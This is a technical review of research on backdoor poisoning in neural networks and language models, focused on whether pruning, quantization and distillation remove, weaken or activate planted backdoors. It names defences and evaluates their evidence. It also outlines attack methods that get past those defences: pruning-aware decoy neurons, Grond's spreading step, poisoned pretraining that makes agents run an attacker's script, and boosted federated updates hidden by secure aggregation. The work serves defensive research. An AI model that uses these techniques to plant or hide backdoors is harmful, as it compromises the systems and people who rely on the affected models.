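A backdoor is extra behaviour, so a network needs capacity to store it on top of its ordinary task. Compression works because most trained networks have more capacity than that task requires. If a backdoor is stored in the surplus, removing the surplus should also remove the backdoor, with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) based a defence on this argument in *Fine-Pruning*. They started from Gu and colleagues' finding that some neurons respond only to the trigger, and saw such neurons in face and speech recognition networks as well. Distillation also fits the argument, since most ordinary backdoors do not transfer to a student model trained on clean data.

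### A weight that clean images never use

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into "day" and "night" using two features. The brightness of the centre, x₁, is 1 in day images and −1 in night images. The brightness of one corner, x₂, is 0 in every clean image. The classifier answers "day" when this score is positive:

score = w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂ + c

Training on clean data gives w₁ = 1 and c = 0 but doesn't constrain w₂, because x₂ is always zero in that data. An attacker can therefore raise w₂ to, say, 0.5 by adding night images with a corner brightness of 3 and the label "day".

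| Image | Score with both weights | Score without w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 1 | 1 |
| Night | −1 | −1 |
| Night with the trigger | 0.5 | −1 |

Deleting w₂ removes the backdoor without changing the network's output on clean images. A tool that removes small weights would delete w₂, but only because it is smaller than w₁. If the corner brightness were 1, the attacker would need a w₂ above 1, and the same tool would delete w₁ instead. A tool that removes weights clean images don't use would delete w₂ in both cases.

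Now suppose the trigger brightens the centre by 0.5. A night image with the trigger has x₁ = −0.5, still on the night side of zero. No clean image has a value between −1 and 1, so training can fit the attacker's labels by raising c to 0.75. Clean night images then score −0.25, day images score 1.75, and night images with the trigger score 0.25, so the classifier labels them "day". Deleting w₂ has no effect on this backdoor. Deleting w₁ gives every image a score of 0.75, so the classifier answers "day" to everything. Because the backdoor and the ordinary task depend on the same weight, pruning cannot remove the backdoor and keep the classifier working.

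### Memorization capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021) formalized the idea of spare capacity in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. They consider two classes, −1 and +1, and a learner that chooses a classifier with the fewest training errors from a fixed set H. The true classifier h* belongs to H, and adding a trigger must not change an input's true class.

H has a memorization capacity of at least k if there are k separate, non-empty sets of inputs, X₁ to X_k, such that for every choice of labels b₁ to b_k, H contains a classifier ĥ with

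ĥ(x) = bᵢ for every x in Xᵢ

P(ĥ(x) = h*(x)) = 1 for a random clean input x

The capacity is the largest such k, the number of regions that a classifier could label in any way without losing accuracy on clean data. In the day-and-night example, night images with a bright corner form one such region.

Manoj and Blum proved that a backdoor is possible whenever the capacity is at least 1, counting only regions that a trigger can produce from inputs outside the target class. The attacker needs a number of poisoned examples on the order of

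(VC(H) + log(1/δ)) / ε

Here ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, and δ is the probability that the whole attack fails. VC(H), the VC dimension, measures how rich the set of classifiers H is by the largest number of points that H can label in every possible way. The amount of clean data does not appear in the formula, so a large clean dataset does not protect the learner.

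They also proved the converse, that no attack can succeed when the capacity is zero. They count an attack as successful only if a classifier fits all the clean and poisoned examples perfectly. The theorem therefore does not rule out attacks that slightly reduce clean accuracy, as many real ones do.

Linear classifiers illustrate both results. If inputs have d features but clean data occupies only an s-dimensional part of that space, and a trigger may add anything to an input, the capacity is at least d − s. The day-and-night example has two features and clean data along one line, so its capacity is at least 1. Manoj and Blum's example of zero capacity uses linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, and clean data that fills a convex region containing every possible input. Any other boundary would misclassify a slice of that region, and therefore some clean inputs. Likewise,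 the trigger that brightens the centre would fail if clean images came in every brightness from −1 to 1, because raising c would then misclassify some of them.

### Fine-Pruning and the attack that followed

In Liu and colleagues' method, the defender runs the network on clean inputs, records the average activity of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and deletes neurons one by one, starting with the least active. The defender stops once accuracy on clean inputs has fallen by more than 4%.

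The pruning tests covered a face recogniser triggered by a pair of sunglasses, a speech recogniser triggered by a noise pattern, and a traffic-sign detector triggered by a Post-it note. Deleting the first neurons had no effect, because neither clean nor triggered inputs used them. Later deletions removed neurons that only the trigger activated, and attack success dropped sharply once 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were gone, with clean accuracy still close to its original level. When the defender stopped pruning, the attack success rate had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

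The same paper then defeated this defence. Its pruning-aware attack has four steps:

1. Train the network on clean data.
2. Delete the neurons that clean inputs leave inactive.
3. Train the smaller network on poisoned data, restoring a neuron if there is too little room for both behaviours.
4. Put the deleted neurons back, with settings that keep them inactive.

The restored neurons are decoys, so a defender who prunes the least active neurons removes them and leaves the backdoor in place. In the face recogniser, attack success fell only after clean accuracy had dropped below 23%. In the speech recogniser, reducing attack success to 13% now lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% before.

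Liu and colleagues responded by fine-tuning the pruned network on clean data. They call this combination of pruning and fine-tuning "fine-pruning". The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| System and attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces, pruning-aware | 99.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Speech, ordinary | 77.0 | 43.5 | 2.0 |
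| Speech, pruning-aware | 78.0 | 52.0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 |
| Traffic signs, pruning-aware | 89.9 | 41.9 | 36.6 |

Fine-tuning alone often fails against an ordinary backdoor because clean data does not activate the backdoor's neurons, so training leaves their weights unchanged. Pruning removes those neurons. In the pruning-aware attack, the backdoor shares neurons with the ordinary task, so fine-tuning on clean data changes them. Much of the protection comes from this fine-tuning, which an owner who prunes only to save memory may skip.

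### Looking for sensitive neurons

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, looked for a better sign of a backdoor than inactivity. They changed each neuron's weights and biases by up to a fixed percentage, choosing the changes that most harmed performance on clean images. Backdoored networks failed with smaller changes than clean ones did, and they misclassified most of these images as the attacker's class even though no image contained the trigger. This is probably because the changes activate neurons that normally respond only to the trigger.

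Their method, Adversarial Neuron Pruning or ANP, gives each neuron a mask m between 0 and 1 and searches for the masks that minimise

α × L(m) + (1 − α) × max L(m, δ, ξ)

L(m) is the error on clean images with the masks applied. The second term is the error after the worst changes δ to the weights and ξ to the biases, each limited to size ε. Wu and Wang set α to 0.2 and ε to 0.4, then deleted every neuron with a mask below 0.2. The search works with little data because it sets only one mask per neuron, and a ResNet18 has only 4,810 neurons.

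With 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, ANP cut attack success from above 92% to below 1% for five of six attacks and to 4% for the other. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points on average. Pruning about 5% of the neurons in the ResNet18 was enough to remove the backdoor. ANP also worked on MobileNetV2, which has much less spare capacity, but pruning more than 5% of its neurons greatly reduced accuracy.

These results support the idea that pruning can remove backdoors, but they weaken the spare-capacity explanation. Fine-Pruning had to delete most of a layer before the backdoor failed, while ANP deleted a few well-chosen neurons across the network. If the choice of neurons matters this much, an ordinary compression tool, which selects them by other criteria, will remove a backdoor only by chance.

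### Results from 2025 and 2026

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, tested 12 existing attacks against 17 defences. The table compares the remaining attack success rates, in per cent, with those from Wu and Wang for two of the oldest attacks. BadNets uses a small patch as its trigger, and Blend mixes a faint picture into the whole image. Both studies used a ResNet18 and CIFAR-10.

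| Study | BadNets, Fine-Pruning | BadNets, ANP | Blend, Fine-Pruning | Blend, ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Wang | 5.3 | 0.5 | 65.4 | 0.5 |
| Xu, Liu and colleagues | 71.7 | 1.1 | 100.0 | 0.3 |

Fine-Pruning did worse in the later study even though it had five times as many clean images. Seven of the 12 attacks still had success rates above 70% after Fine-Pruning. After ANP, only one had a success rate above 60%, but four others still had rates between about 10% and 49%.

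Xu, Liu and colleagues then built an attack, Grond, to survive pruning. After each pass through the training data, the attacker looks for neurons that seem too sensitive and replaces their weights with the layer's average. This spreads the backdoor across the network so that it no longer relies on a few prominent neurons. With 5% of the training data poisoned, Grond succeeded 99.7% of the time after Fine-Pruning and 94.0% after ANP. Part of this resistance may come from the trigger, which the attacker calculates on a clean network to push images towards the target class, because pruning cannot remove a weakness that clean networks share. The spreading step also contributes, since adding it to older attacks made most of them harder to remove.

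In an October 2026 evaluation, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, reran BackdoorBench, a widely used benchmark, and counted a backdoor as removed if its success rate fell to 5% or less. Fine-Pruning removed BadNets in all 11 runs. But against four other attacks, fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and a repair method based on distillation together removed the backdoor in only 1 of 69 attempts.

The disagreement over BadNets probably comes from how each group trained its backdoored networks. Training normally takes smaller and smaller steps towards the end. When Xu, Xu and Zhu left out this reduction, the same three methods removed BadNets in 15 of 33 attempts instead of all 33. Someone who downloads a model usually doesn't know how it was trained, so a defence that depends on such a detail is hard to rely on.

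They also measured how much each defence lowers accuracy on a network that nobody has poisoned, because an owner who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor accepts this loss either way. Fine-Pruning lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points and ANP by 2.5. The benchmark sets ANP's cut-off by checking attack success on the test set, which a real defender cannot do without the trigger. With a rule that did not use this information, ANP lowered clean accuracy by 6.4 points.

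Pruning has done less well outside image classification:

- In object detectors, *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) found no setting of Fine-Pruning that worked. In three designs, attack success fell below 50% only at pruning thresholds above 50% to 70%, by which point the detector itself had collapsed. One family of attacks became more successful as pruning increased.
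- In a model that generates molecules, *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) reports attack success of 95% after Fine-Pruning at a ratio of 10%, 67% at 20% and 54% at 30%. At 30%, only 86% of the molecules generated without the trigger were still valid.
- In a text classifier, *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) found that one pruning method cut attack success from 35% to 30% for a trigger based on writing style. Fine-tuning with larger steps, and no pruning, reached 28%.

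### Fewer weights, but still enough room

A network can lose most of its weights and still have a memorization capacity above zero. The day-and-night classifier, for example, has room for a backdoor with only w₁ and c. In the speech and traffic-sign networks, Liu and colleagues' pruning-aware attack fitted both the ordinary task and the backdoor into 3% to 15% of the last convolutional layer's neurons.

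Manoj and Blum give an example in which the remaining room can be calculated. The inputs are numbers from 0 to 1, clean data covers the whole range, and the true class switches s times along it. If the learner's classifiers may switch up to d times, then

capacity ≥ (d − s) / 2, rounded down

With s = 2 and d = 100, the capacity is at least 49. Cutting d to 10 removes 90% of the permitted switches but still leaves a capacity of at least 4, and a single backdoor needs only 1. Two extra switches are enough to mislabel one point, which doesn't affect clean accuracy.

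Compression would have to reduce the capacity to zero to rule out a backdoor this way. That seems unachievable for a useful image classifier. Photographs make up a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels, so clean data nearly always leaves some region unconstrained that a trigger can reach.

The theorems also describe what training can put into a network, but owners usually compress a network after training. Whether a backdoor survives then depends on which weights compression changes. Pruning removes a backdoor if it happens to delete the weights that carry the backdoor. Tian and colleagues showed that pruning can also activate a backdoor, if the attacker has arranged for it to delete the weights that hide the backdoor. There is less reason to expect quantization to remove a backdoor, because it keeps every weight and changes most of them only slightly.

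### Do smaller language models need more poison?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. If limited capacity protected networks, the small models should have been harder to backdoor than the large ones. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

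This suggests that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, as Manoj and Blum's formula would predict. It is weaker evidence about the effect of model size, because the larger models also trained on far more clean text. They may have needed fewer examples to learn the backdoor, while the extra clean text diluted the poison and offset that advantage. But dilution seems to have little effect. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a single 8-billion-parameter model, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a similar pattern in 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter agent. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and most attempts began to work at about 1,000.

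In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) separated model size from the amount of data by training models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent. The backdoor made the agent download and run an attacker's script. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic" in one version and a rare string of symbols in the other. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which the agent issued the harmful command in at least one of 32 attempts.

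| Parameters | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

Smaller models were clearly harder to backdoor here, which is the best evidence from language models for the spare-capacity argument. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models better retain a rare association through later training. Souly and colleagues tested a simpler behaviour and skipped that later training, which may be why they saw no difference between sizes. Neither study measured how many poisoned documents each model size needs for the agent backdoor, since Hu and colleagues tried lower poisoning rates only on the largest model.

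Even the smallest agent ran the script on about one prompt in eight, so its small size reduced the risk but did not remove it. These models were also small from the start. A 4-billion-parameter model compressed to a quarter of its file size differs from a model trained with a quarter of the parameters, because it learned the backdoor before compression, using all of its parameters.

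## Does compression help an attacker who did not plan for it?

An attacker who poisons someone else's training data usually can't control what happens to the model afterwards, and may not know whether anyone will compress it. If compression strengthens the resulting backdoor anyway, poisoning is more dangerous than tests on full-precision models suggest. Otherwise, compression adds risk only from attackers who plan for it, and most of them need more control over training.

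### Where the general claim comes from

In their summary of earlier work, Usynin and colleagues make the general claim that compression reduces robustness to backdoor attacks. They contrast this with findings that compression weakens most attacks made while a network is in use, because the attacker must change the input more when the network has fewer possible values. They cite only Ma and colleagues for the backdoor claim, and do not mention that Ma and colleagues prepared every attacked model for 8-bit rounding.

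The omission changes the meaning, because the backdoor in those models worked at full precision until the second stage of the attack hid it. An attacker who stopped after the first stage would have had a working backdoor before and after conversion. The experiments therefore show that rounding can restore a backdoor that was deliberately hidden, but they give no evidence that rounding strengthens an ordinary one.

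Usynin and colleagues trained two sizes of ResNet on CIFAR-10 and on children's chest X-rays, with one honest and one hostile participant. The hostile participant's adversarial examples made up 10% to 40% of the training data and changed each pixel by at most 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. After training, the researchers converted the weights and activations to 8 bits, which cut the models' size by about three-quarters and changed their accuracy by no more than 1%.

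Quantization made no significant difference to the strongest insider's attack, although the test could detect a change. Differentially private training, which limits the influence of each training example and adds noise, greatly reduced the damage even when 40% of the data was hostile. But the result doesn't measure a backdoor, because each adversarial image carries its own small changes and the network has no single pattern to connect with the attacker's class.

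### Ordinary backdoors at 8 and 4 bits

More direct evidence comes from the baseline that Hong and colleagues used to judge their compression-activated backdoors. They retrained clean networks, without simulating quantization, on data in which 20% of the images carried a white square, and then quantized the networks. The table gives percentages.

| Network and data | Attack success, 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | Clean accuracy, 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
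|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 98.5 | 98.7 | 12.2 | 83.2 | 83.2 | 72.9 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 96.2 | 96.1 | 88.3 | 83.8 | 83.7 | 72.7 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 34.9 | 91.7 | 91.5 | 75.4 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 97.7 | 99.5 | 94.3 | 88.9 | 70.8 | 15.2 |
| AlexNet, Tiny ImageNet | 99.3 | 99.1 | 15.4 | 41.3 | 41.3 | 20.6 |
| VGG16, Tiny ImageNet | 99.6 | 99.6 | 95.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 29.5 |
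| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 99.4 | 99.4 | 4.2 | 55.8 | 55.6 | 45.2 |
| MobileNetV2, Tiny ImageNet | 98.9 | 97.9 | 0.0 | 39.9 | 39.0 | 1.9 |

At 8 bits, the attack's success rate changed by less than 2 points in every case and rose in only two. The larger rise was in MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10, which also lost 18 points of clean accuracy. At 4 bits, the success rate fell in all eight cases.

MobileNetV2's 94.3% attack success rate at 4 bits probably reflects a broken network rather than a surviving backdoor. The network classified only 15.2% of clean images correctly. A network that assigned every image to the attacker's class would score 10% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 100% on attack success, even without a backdoor.

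The fall in ResNet18 is more informative, because at 4 bits on Tiny ImageNet it lost about a fifth of its clean accuracy and nearly all of its backdoor. VGG16 kept most of its backdoor on both datasets, so the outcome depends on the network. It may also depend on the rounding method. Hong and colleagues used one scale for each layer, so a few large weights could widen the spacing between rounded values until many small weights rounded to zero. Pandey and Ye gave each filter its own scale, and their ResNet18 backdoor still worked on most images at 4 bits.

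Single results in the table deserve some caution. Across the 40 backdoored AlexNets that Hong and colleagues tested separately, the change was between 7 and 12 points. The AlexNet in the table changed by 0.2 points at 8 bits and 86 points at 4 bits on CIFAR-10, both outside that range.

In *Capturing the Effects of Quantization on Trojans in Code LLMs*, Hussain, Alipour and colleagues (2025) tested whether quantizing language models makes poisoning worse or milder. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Code Llama, each with 7 billion parameters, to turn questions into database queries. Half of the 62,861 training examples contained an eight-word trigger phrase and an answer with a command that deletes the table. They then loaded the fine-tuned models at full precision, 8 bits and 4 bits.

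Quantization made no significant difference to Llama 2. In Code Llama, it lowered the attack success rate, particularly at 4 bits. Code Llama also wrote better queries at 4 bits than at full precision, and the clean model improved by 15% or more on several measures. Rounding normally lowers quality somewhat, so something other than the loss of precision may have affected these results.

Evans and Tanner tested low-rank compression, which keeps only the strongest patterns in a table of weights, on the last layer of image classifiers. Their control models had backdoors at every precision, and compression changed the success rates by no more than about 0.1 points. But they had trained those models to respond to the trigger both before and after compression, so the results don't show what happens when an attacker has not planned for it.

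### Pruned networks that learn the backdoor again

The best sign that compression might help an unprepared attacker comes from pruning. Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning with Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, studied "lottery tickets", small parts of a network that can reach about the same accuracy as the whole when trained. They poisoned 5% of the data, pruned whole channels early in training and then retrained what was left. The table gives their results, in per cent, for a white-square trigger.

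| Network and data | Attack success, unpruned | 30% pruned | 50% pruned | 70% pruned | Clean accuracy, unpruned | 70% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 95.6 | 96.4 | 96.6 | 96.7 | 92.6 | 92.3 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 87.5 | 89.1 | 90.3 | 90.6 | 70.0 | 63.0 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 97.4 | 97.2 | 90.7 | 90.1 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 89.0 | 87.6 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 69.5 | 65.0 |

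The success rate was above 99% at every pruning level when the trigger was a random pattern. Yin and colleagues conclude that pruned networks are "equally vulnerable", which fits most of these figures.

VGG16 on CIFAR-100 is the exception. The attack's success rate rose at each step, and the share of images on which it failed fell by a quarter, from 12.5% to 9.4%. But the rise is small, and Yin and colleagues do not report how much results varied between runs. Clean accuracy also fell by 7 points. When a network recognises the ordinary contents of an image less well, the trigger may have more influence on its output, in which case the attack succeeds more often because the model is worse overall.

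How they measured success matters more, because they retrained each pruned network on clean data to measure clean accuracy and separately on poisoned data to measure attack success. The two figures therefore describe different networks, and the ones retrained on poisoned data had another chance to learn the backdoor after pruning. So the experiment tests whether a small network can learn a backdoor, not whether pruning strengthens one it already has.

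An attacker who never thought about pruning can still affect it if the network is pruned while it learns from poisoned data, because the poison helps determine which parts remain. Yin and colleagues fixed all the random choices, so repeated runs on clean data kept exactly the same channels. When they poisoned the CIFAR-100 data with a white square, the pattern of kept and deleted channels in VGG16 matched the clean one by only 67% to 76%.

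In *Quarantine*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) poisoned only 1% of the data and pruned much further. They repeatedly removed the smallest 20% of the remaining weights and retrained on the same poisoned data. Up to about 90% pruning, attack success and clean accuracy stayed close to their original levels. In a small ResNet with only 0.05% of its weights left, attack success was still 94.5%, but clean accuracy had fallen to 11.4%. They conclude that the features behind a backdoor withstand pruning better than ordinary features.

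That conclusion may be right, but 11.4% accuracy is close to chance on ten classes, so the network could also be assigning almost every input to the attacker's class. The control offers some support for that reading, because the detection score wrongly indicated a peak in attack success in 2 of 10 runs on unpoisoned data. Nobody would deploy a classifier with 11% accuracy, and at pruning levels an owner might use, the experiment found no advantage for the attacker.

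### Why a rise could hardly show

Nearly all these backdoors worked on more than 95% of images before compression. In Hong and colleagues' baseline, the ResNet18 backdoor had a 98.3% success rate, which could rise by only 1.7 points however much quantization strengthened it. Pandey and Ye's procedure rejects any backdoored model with a success rate below 95%, which makes sense for testing detectors but excludes the models in which a rise would be easiest to see.

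A simple calculation indicates how much this can hide. Suppose the trigger pushes every image towards the attacker's class with the same force, and the force needed to move an image into that class follows a bell curve across images. Suppose also that compression strengthens or weakens the push by half a standard deviation of that curve.

| Success before compression | After a stronger push | After a weaker push |
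|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| 50% | 69.1% | 30.9% |
| 10% | 21.7% | 3.7% |

The same strengthening raises a backdoor's success rate by 19 percentage points if it works half the time, but by less than 1 point if it already works 99% of the time. We can therefore use heavily poisoned models to see whether compression destroys a backdoor, as it sometimes did at 4 bits, but they are almost useless for testing whether compression strengthens one.

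Weaker backdoors are also realistic, because an attacker who controls little of the data, or wants to avoid notice, will use little poison. But reducing the poison somewhat is not enough to produce a weak backdoor. When Hong and colleagues cut the poisoned share of the data from 20% to 5%, the ordinary attack still had a high success rate in every case. Yin and colleagues also varied the share, but for that comparison they report only clean accuracy, which does not measure the attack's success.

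### Scarce poison and smaller models

Research on model size comes closer to the question, because some of it uses so little poison that the model does not always learn the backdoor. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) used as few as 75 poisoned examples to attack models that learn to match images with captions. It scored the backdoor by how much more similar the model's representations of two images become when both contain the trigger, measured in standard deviations. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor. At 5 million, the score was 5.4 in some runs and 0.3 in others, and at 30 million it was always between 5.1 and 5.9.

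These results are the opposite of what we would expect if small size helped the attacker. A 2023 comparison of triggers for image classifiers, also titled *SoK*, likewise found that models with more capacity were more vulnerable. Both studies fit the argument about spare memorization capacity, though neither tested compression.

The evidence from language models is divided on whether smaller models are easier to poison. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) found that larger models were more susceptible on average at the same poisoning rate, but the Gemma 2 family seemed to show the opposite. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023), a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA reached 100% attack success with 3% of the data poisoned. The 13-billion version needed at least 5% for a similar result, and the 30-billion version at least 10%. The paper attributes this to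 larger models needing more examples to adjust all their parameters during fine-tuning.

The results of Souly and colleagues don't show which view is right, because their larger models also trained on more clean text. On balance, the studies of model size give more reason to expect a small model to resist scarce poisoned data than to be especially vulnerable to it. But they all compare models whose size was fixed before training, so they are most relevant to networks pruned before training.

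### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these studies varies both the amount of poison and the level of compression and reports attack success for weak backdoors. A suitable experiment would train networks with, for example, 0, 5, 10, 25, 50, 100 and 500 poisoned images among CIFAR-10's 50,000, and compress each network to several levels. It would also have to distinguish between three points at which compression can happen.

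| Time of compression | Procedure | Meaning of a higher success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Train a smaller or already pruned network on the poisoned data | A small network learns the backdoor from fewer examples |
| During training | Simulate rounding, or prune in stages, while the network learns from the poisoned data | Training fits the compressed network to the poison |
| After training | Round or prune the finished network and train it no further | Compression strengthens a backdoor that is already there |

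The experiment in the last row would take the least compute, because an experimenter can compress one trained network to every level. Seven amounts of poison with 20 runs each would take 140 trained networks. Repeated runs are essential where poison is scarce, because the same size of model can score 5.4 or 0.3.

The trigger should be small, because the 2023 *SoK* found that the poisoning rate hardly mattered when the trigger was large, and a large trigger would again lead to the problem of attack success rates near 100%. The experimenter should report both the number of poisoned images and their share. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) kept the share at 1% while enlarging the training set from 500 to 50,000 images, and found that some attacks became stronger and others weaker.

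Any fine-tuning after compression needs a separate test. Chen, Zhang and colleagues point out that when a defender prunes a network and then fine-tunes it on clean data, nobody can tell which step weakened the backdoor. When the fine-tuning data is poisoned, as in Yin and colleagues' experiment, nobody can tell which step strengthened it.

Unpoisoned networks are needed for comparison, because compression can push images into the attacker's class by damaging the network in general. Let A(p, c) be the attack success rate with p poisoned images at compression level c, where c = 0 means no compression. The effect on the backdoor itself is then:

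Effect = [A(p, c) − A(0, c)] − [A(p, 0) − A(0, 0)]

Suppose training on 50 poisoned images gives an attack success rate of 20% at full precision and 26% at 4 bits, while unpoisoned networks assign 1% and 5% of the same test images to the attacker's class. Subtracting these baselines leaves 19 and 21 points, so the poisoning accounts for only 2 points of the 6-point rise.

A small rise in the attack's success rate could come from random disturbance. In the bell-curve example, suppose compression makes the push vary at random between images, with a standard deviation half that of the original curve, and leaves its average unchanged. A 10% success rate would rise to 12.6%, while a 99% rate would fall to 98.1%. A suitable control is to add random noise of the same size as the rounding errors, as Hong and colleagues did in another test. If noise raises the success rate as much as rounding does,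 the cause is not specific to quantization.

A finer measure than attack success would help too. Hussain and colleagues propose the payload signal, which adds up the probabilities that a language model gives to the attacker's words at every step of its output:

Payload signal = sum over output steps of the probabilities of the attacker's words

If quantization raised the probability of the deletion command from 30% to 45% while a harmless command stayed at 50%, the attack would fail both before and after quantization in a model that always picks the most likely word. The payload signal would still show the increase.

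The result for compression after training matters most to owners, because they usually compress finished models. If such compression clearly strengthens the response to a trigger, a backdoor that is weak at full precision could become serious in the deployed model, even if the attacker never planned for compression.

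## Can a few participants in shared training plant a backdoor that compression activates?

In most of the attacks described so far, the attacker trains the whole model or prepares its finished weights. A participant in federated learning has less control because the server combines each malicious update with honest participants' updates. Hong and colleagues found that fine-tuning a finished model on clean data removed their compression-activated backdoor, and honest participants do something similar in every round. Even so, 5 out of 100 participants planted such a backdoor in a simulation by Hong and colleagues.

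### What averaging does to a malicious update

*Robust Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning* (2025) writes the poisoned model as a plain average of honest and malicious contributions. If n participants count equally, their updates u₁ to uₙ change a weight w to

w′ = w + (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

Suppose the rounding step is 0.1 and the weight is 0.04, which rounds to 0. The attacker wants it at 0.06, which rounds to 0.1. If one of ten participants sends an update of +0.02 and the other nine leave the weight alone, averaging moves it only to 0.042. The attacker needs six such updates to push it past 0.05.

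Enlarging the update is faster. An update of +0.2, ten times the desired change, moves the weight to 0.06 in one round. Attackers can also claim to hold more data than they do, which makes their updates count for more in the usual average. *FedDefender* (2023) found that a lone participant could not plant an ordinary backdoor without overstating the number of examples behind its update. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoors in federated learning, counts every participant equally to prevent this.

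Enlarging an update does not cancel the honest ones. If the other nine participants each lower the weight by 0.02, the attacker's +0.2 again brings it only to 0.042, which still rounds to 0. A shift of that size would barely affect an ordinary backdoor, but a compression-activated one depends on which side of a rounding boundary each weight falls. Honest updates usually shrink as training converges, so this attacker has good reason to wait until the model is nearly finished.

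Secure aggregation makes an enlarged update harder to detect. In a common version, each pair of participants agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Each update looks random, but the random numbers cancel when the server sums the updates. The server learns only that sum. This protects participants' privacy but prevents the server from noticing that one update is ten times larger than the rest.

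### Five participants out of a hundred

Hong and colleagues trained an AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with 100 participants, each holding 500 randomly chosen images that nobody else had. The attacker controlled five of the participants. In each round, the server picked ten participants at random.

The five malicious participants behaved honestly for about 2,000 rounds, until the model was reasonably accurate. They then used the same training method as in Hong and colleagues' main attack, but only on their own images. They did not know what the other participants sent or how the server combined the updates.

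Over the next 350 rounds, the attack success rate in the quantized model rose from 20% to 81%. At full precision it stayed below 20%, and accuracy remained above 78%. When Hong and colleagues controlled all the training of an AlexNet, the backdoor succeeded about 95% of the time after quantization, compared with 81% for the five participants.

The five attackers did this with few updates. With random selection, they send about 175 of the 3,500 updates in 350 rounds, and about 58% of rounds include none of them. The honest participants' updates evidently did not undo the attackers' changes as fast as the attackers added them.

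A server operator who tested only the full-precision model would have seen little wrong. Even if the operator had known the trigger, the model would have assigned fewer than one in five images containing it to the attacker's class, compared with about 10% for a model with no backdoor. Secure aggregation would not have stopped the operator from quantizing the shared model and testing that version, but finding the backdoor would still have required the trigger or a good reconstruction of it.

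The 81% figure is less convincing because Hong and colleagues don't give the number of bits used for the backdoor result. In a parallel experiment at 4 bits, the five participants tried to ruin the quantized model's accuracy, which fell from 44% to 26%. The starting value of 44% shows that rounding had already damaged the model badly before the attack. If the backdoor was also tested at 4 bits, it worked in a model that few owners would have deployed. A result at 8 bits, reported with the quantized model's clean accuracy, would be stronger evidence.

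### Where practice would be harder, or easier

The experiment used AlexNet, an old network, and CIFAR-10, a small dataset, so it is weak evidence about large modern models. Five of its 100 participants were attackers, a modest share by the standards of this research, since Dao and colleagues assume 10%. But an attacker would need 50,000 phones to control 5% of a million, so one hostile hospital in a group of 20 is a more realistic way to reach that share.

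The simulation used no robust aggregation (methods that limit the influence of unusual updates), but adding it might not have stopped the attack. *Lockdown* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested several such methods against an ordinary backdoor planted by 4 of 40 participants. The trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values for each weight, lowered attack success only from 66% to 62%. Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, lowered it to 4%, but clean accuracy fell from 91% to 76%. When participants held different mixtures of classes, Krum's clean accuracy was only 43%. Both methods also require access to individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

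Hong and colleagues gave every participant a similar mixture of images, whereas real participants' data often differ widely. This simplification may have made the attack less effective. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, with no defense in place, the backdoor succeeded 66% of the time when the data were evenly mixed and 86% when they were not.

The honest participants' training settings can also change the outcome. In *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, Lachnit and Karame (2025) examined A3FL, a strong attack on ordinary federated learning. In A3FL's original test, the honest participants' learning rate, which controls the size of their training steps, dropped sharply just as the attack began. Lachnit and Karame measured how long the backdoor kept working in more than half of attempts after the attackers left. Using a constant learning rate shortened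 this time by up to 79%, but also reduced clean accuracy by up to 9.7%. A more careful choice of settings shortened it by 98.6% and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points.

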